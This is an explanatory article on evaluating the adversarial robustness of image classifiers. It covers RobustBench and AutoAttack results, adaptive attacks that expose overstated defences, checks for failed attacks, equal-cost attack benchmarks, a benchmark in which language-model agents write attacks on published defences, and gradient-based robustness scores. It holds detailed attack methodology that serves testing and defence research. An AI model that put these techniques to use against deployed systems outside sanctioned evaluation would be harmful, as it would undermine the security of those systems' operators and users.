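The three gradient attacks give similar results on the PGD-trained network, but their results differ by dozens of points on the others. Adversarial interpolation, which trains on images perturbed towards other images, had appeared more than 20 points better than PGD training but turned out to be worse. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. FAB caused no additional misclassifications on this network, while the gradient-free attack caused the most.

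### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and colleagues started in 2020, tests defended networks with AutoAttack and ranks them by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. Around the end of 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network had 65.87% accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255. On 2 April 2026, the leader was Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 2024, with 73.71%. For ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the best reported result in mid-2024 was 59.64%, from a method called MeanSparse.

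For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the lowest known accuracy is almost the same as AutoAttack's result. A newer attack, MALT, lowered the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

AutoAttack is less reliable for networks with unusual components. MeanSparse adds a step to a trained network that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their average. Another method adds a neural ODE, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table compares such networks with the ones on which they were built, all at 8/255:

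| Added component | Data | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to add one to five points but left the network slightly less robust than before. APGD with BPDA, which replaces the gradient of the troublesome step, revealed this for MeanSparse, and perturbations transferred from the original network revealed it for the neural ODE.

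### What the standard suite misses

These attacks were adaptive, meaning that someone designed each one for the specific defence it targeted. RobustBench accepts that adaptive tests are valuable but argues that nobody can standardise them. It therefore generally admits only networks that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. AutoAttack's good record on the leaderboard is partly due to these rules.

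Croce and Hein had to change the suite for randomised defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT, and left out FAB for three of the six networks because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo its success. In all nine tests, this version found a lower accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than 10 points in seven. Attacks on detectors, which reject suspicious images, need a different objective because the same image has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and none of AutoAttack's losses includes the detector.

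The suite can also overestimate the robustness of a network that has no unusual components. The margin is the correct class's score minus the runner-up's, and one score's gradient can outweigh the other's, a problem known as imbalanced gradients. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and a single input may change by up to 1 in either direction. Raising the input lowers the runner-up's score at a rate of 1 and the correct score at a rate of 3, but the correct score changes only within 0.1 of the clean input. PGD from the clean input moves to +0.1, where the margin is 0.3, and turns back whenever it goes further. A perturbation of −1 would succeed, because it raises the correct score by 0.3 and the runner-up's by 1, which brings the margin to −0.2.

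The Margin Decomposition attack follows each score's gradient separately before combining them, so it can find this perturbation. Talluri cites a result in which the attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks, though that count doesn't show by how much.

Robust accuracy under one norm is also a poor guide to robustness against other changes to an image. Talluri cites a comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which the worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

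### Telling a robust model from a failed attack

When an attack leaves high accuracy, a few comparisons can reveal whether the attack is at fault.

More steps should never make an attack less effective, provided that it returns the best point it has found. If the model's accuracy is higher after 100 steps than after 10, the attack is probably overshooting or returning its last point instead of its best.

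An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should reduce a model's accuracy to 0%. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other, including one that the model assigns to a different class. An attack that still fails at this budget isn't searching properly. Such a failure led Athalye and colleagues to suspect that Defense-GAN was breaking the gradient.

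Attacks that don't use the model's gradient should not do better than attacks that do. The k-winners-take-all network fails this check against Square Attack, and the neural ODE fails it against transferred perturbations. Smaller violations are common. Square Attack was at least as strong as every gradient attack on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including the PGD-trained network, whose robustness has largely held up.

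The loss should also rise along the attack's path. If it goes up and down, the steps may be too large or the gradient may be noisy or wrong. APGD's first condition checks this automatically, but the algorithm can respond only by taking smaller steps.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), by Maura Pintor and colleagues, turns checks of this kind into measurements that a program can make during an attack. Its six indicators look for these problems:

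1. **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero or the software can't compute it.
2. **Unstable predictions:** the model's output changes from run to run on the same image.
3. **Silent success:** the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point.
4. **Incomplete optimisation:** the loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
5. **Transfer failure:** the perturbation fooled the stand-in model used to compute it but not the real defence.
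6. **Unconstrained failure:** the attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation.

After a silent success, the tester only has to return the best point the attack found. After a transfer failure, the tester needs a stand-in that imitates the defence more closely. If optimisation was incomplete, the attack needs more steps or a better step size.

Talluri's testing program, AUTO-ART, uses another measure, the first-order stationarity condition. It calculates how much further the linearised loss could rise within the budget. For an ℓ∞ limit, this is

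ε‖g‖₁ − ηᵀg,

where η is the current perturbation and g is the gradient there. If g = (4, −2, 1), ε = 0.1 and η = (0.1, −0.1, −0.1), the best possible value of ηᵀg is 0.7 and the current value is 0.5, so a gain of 0.2 remains. A large value means that the attack stopped too early. A small one can be misleading, because a gradient of zero also gives a value of zero and makes a completely blocked attack look finished.

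Talluri reports that when AUTO-ART's screening flagged masking, it was right 92% of the time. The other 8% were false alarms, and the figure doesn't show how many masked models the screening missed.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Comparing attacks by their number of steps can also lead to choosing a poor one, because a step takes more computation in some attacks than in others. On a ten-class network, a DeepFool step needs the gradients of all ten scores, while a PGD step needs only one gradient. Sheatsley and colleagues note that researchers have largely overlooked how much computation attacks need.

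*AttackBench* (2024) gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. It scores each attack by how close its robustness curve comes to the best that all the attacks achieve together, much as Scionis and colleagues later did. The benchmark covers more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Only a few attacks consistently outperformed the rest. The comparison also uncovered bugs that made some attacks weaker than described or stopped them from running.

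### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive attacks take experts time to build, so researchers have tested whether AI agents can build them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within the usual budget. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

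General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four tasks in order. These are the numbers of real defences on which three language models completed each task:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 12 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 12 | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 6 | 8 | 13 |
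| Attack with PGD | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The agents had trouble with the gradient problems that had misled human testers. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that summed the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. The agent never found the right remedy when a defence obscured its gradients. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

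The later conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives higher scores:

| Attacker | Real defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The scores also don't measure how many of the defences made false claims. For example, the paper on curvature regularisation reported 41.4% robust accuracy for a network with 83.11% clean accuracy, which is slightly below half, so an attack that only confirmed the paper's own result would count as a break. No attack can break a defence that really keeps more than half its accuracy, so even a perfect agent might score less than 100%.

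### Judging robustness from the gradient's structure

Some researchers want to estimate robustness without running an attack. One starting point is perceptual alignment, which means that the input gradients of robust networks tend to highlight the parts of an image that people find relevant. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022) trained classifiers directly for aligned gradients and found that they became significantly more robust, so the connection seems to work in both directions.

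Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, turn this idea into a score called Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA):

1. Compute one loss gradient for an image, using the model's own prediction as the label.
2. Replace the gradient's entries with their signs, in some versions dropping the smallest entries first.
3. Smooth the image and the map of signs, then mark the strongest edges in each.
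4. Measure how well the two sets of edges overlap.

One of the overlap measures is the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared edge pixels divided by the total number in both maps. If each map has 100 edge pixels and they share 60, the score is 0.6.

Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, using ten unlabelled photographs at a time. They checked how often SGA ranked a pair of models in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack. Agreement averaged 83.72%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranged from about 96% for classifiers trained for ℓ2 robustness to about 73% for models that answer questions about images. SGA scored 14 classifiers in 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to evaluate one of them.

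Shuffling the positions of the gradient's entries reduced the agreement to 62.08%, so the spatial pattern carries information. SGA also did better than an estimate based on the distance to the linearised decision boundary, averaging 87.3% on the classifiers compared with 79.4%.

The pattern of the gradient alone can't determine robustness. In a two-class linear model, changing the constant term can halve an image's margin without changing the direction of the gradient. The smallest harmful perturbation is then half as large, but the SGA score stays the same because it depends only on the signs and positions of the gradient's entries.

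In trained networks, too, more perceptually aligned gradients don't always mean more robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) describes networks trained with a small perturbation budget that have well-aligned gradients but are not highly robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, intermediate and excessive robustness, which affect alignment differently.

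A defender could also exploit such a score. Researchers have built a text classifier with deliberately misleading gradients, and the gradient at a clean image is a poor guide to the loss nearby if the loss bends sharply a short distance away. Wang and colleagues reply that training a model for better alignment may also make it more robust. This doesn't address models designed to look aligned without being robust, and they didn't test one.

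The reference ranking is uncertain because it comes from PGD with a single restart. For one group of classifiers, Wang and colleagues also compared it with AutoAttack's ranking, and the two disagreed on only three of 91 pairs. A clearer problem was one vision-language model that PGD ranked first of seven and SGA usually ranked fifth. Without a stronger attack on that model, it is impossible to tell which ranking is closer to the truth. Wang and colleagues recommend SGA for deciding which models to test first and state that its scores are neither security guarantees nor substitutes for attacks.
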